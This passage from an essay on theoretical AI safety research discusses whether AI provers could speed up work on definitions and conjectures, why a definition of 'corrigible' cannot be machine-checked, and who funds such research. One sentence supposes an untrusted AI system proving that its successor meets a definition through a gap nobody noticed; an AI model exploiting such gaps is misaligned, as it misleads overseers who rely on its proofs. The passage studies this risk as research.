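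If AI systems make proofs easy to produce, theorists will still have to decide what to prove. Suppose a theorist spends 30 per cent of the time on proofs and the rest on finding definitions and conjectures. If proofs took no time, this person would work only about 1.4 times as fast, since $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$. AI provers would help even less at present with Altair's agent structure problem, because it has no exact statement to prove or refute.

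AI systems that produce proofs quickly could also speed up the search for definitions. A theorist could propose a measure of optimization and ask an AI system for the simplest object that scores highly. If it answered with something like the bottle cap, the theorist would have within an hour a counterexample that might otherwise have taken weeks to notice. Someone would still have to judge whether the answer was absurd or merely surprising.

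That judgement is also harder to delegate safely. People can use a Lean proof from an AI system they do not trust, because a separate program checks the steps. No program can check that a definition of "corrigible" matches what people meant by the word. An AI system might give a valid proof that its successor satisfied a definition with a gap that nobody had noticed.

A reader of Dewey's essay suggested in 2017 that researchers could use training to make limited AI systems safe and then have those systems develop the theory. If the systems think much faster than people, this could shorten even the work that must happen in sequence. But companies could use the same systems to build more powerful AI. Asked whether language models might speed up theoretical safety research, Manheim said he did not expect them to help it more than they helped research on making AI more capable, so he would count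 the overall effect as a loss.

### Who pays for theory

Governments now pay for some theoretical work on AI safety. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project, an international fund that started with about £15 million and invited proposals in subjects including complexity theory, learning theory and game theory. ARIA, a British agency for ambitious research, set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do.

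Charities also remain important funders. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited applications for about \$40 million in technical safety grants. Most of the topics were experimental, but the list included theoretical work on what neural networks tend to learn. For comparison, MIRI's whole annual budget in 2016 was about \$2 million.

Only a small part of this money is likely to reach agent foundations. A learning theorist like Kosoy can describe theorems to aim for, which makes an application easier to judge. Someone who is still looking for a definition of an agent can promise less and, as in Wentworth's story about Alice, may have nothing to show when the grant ends.
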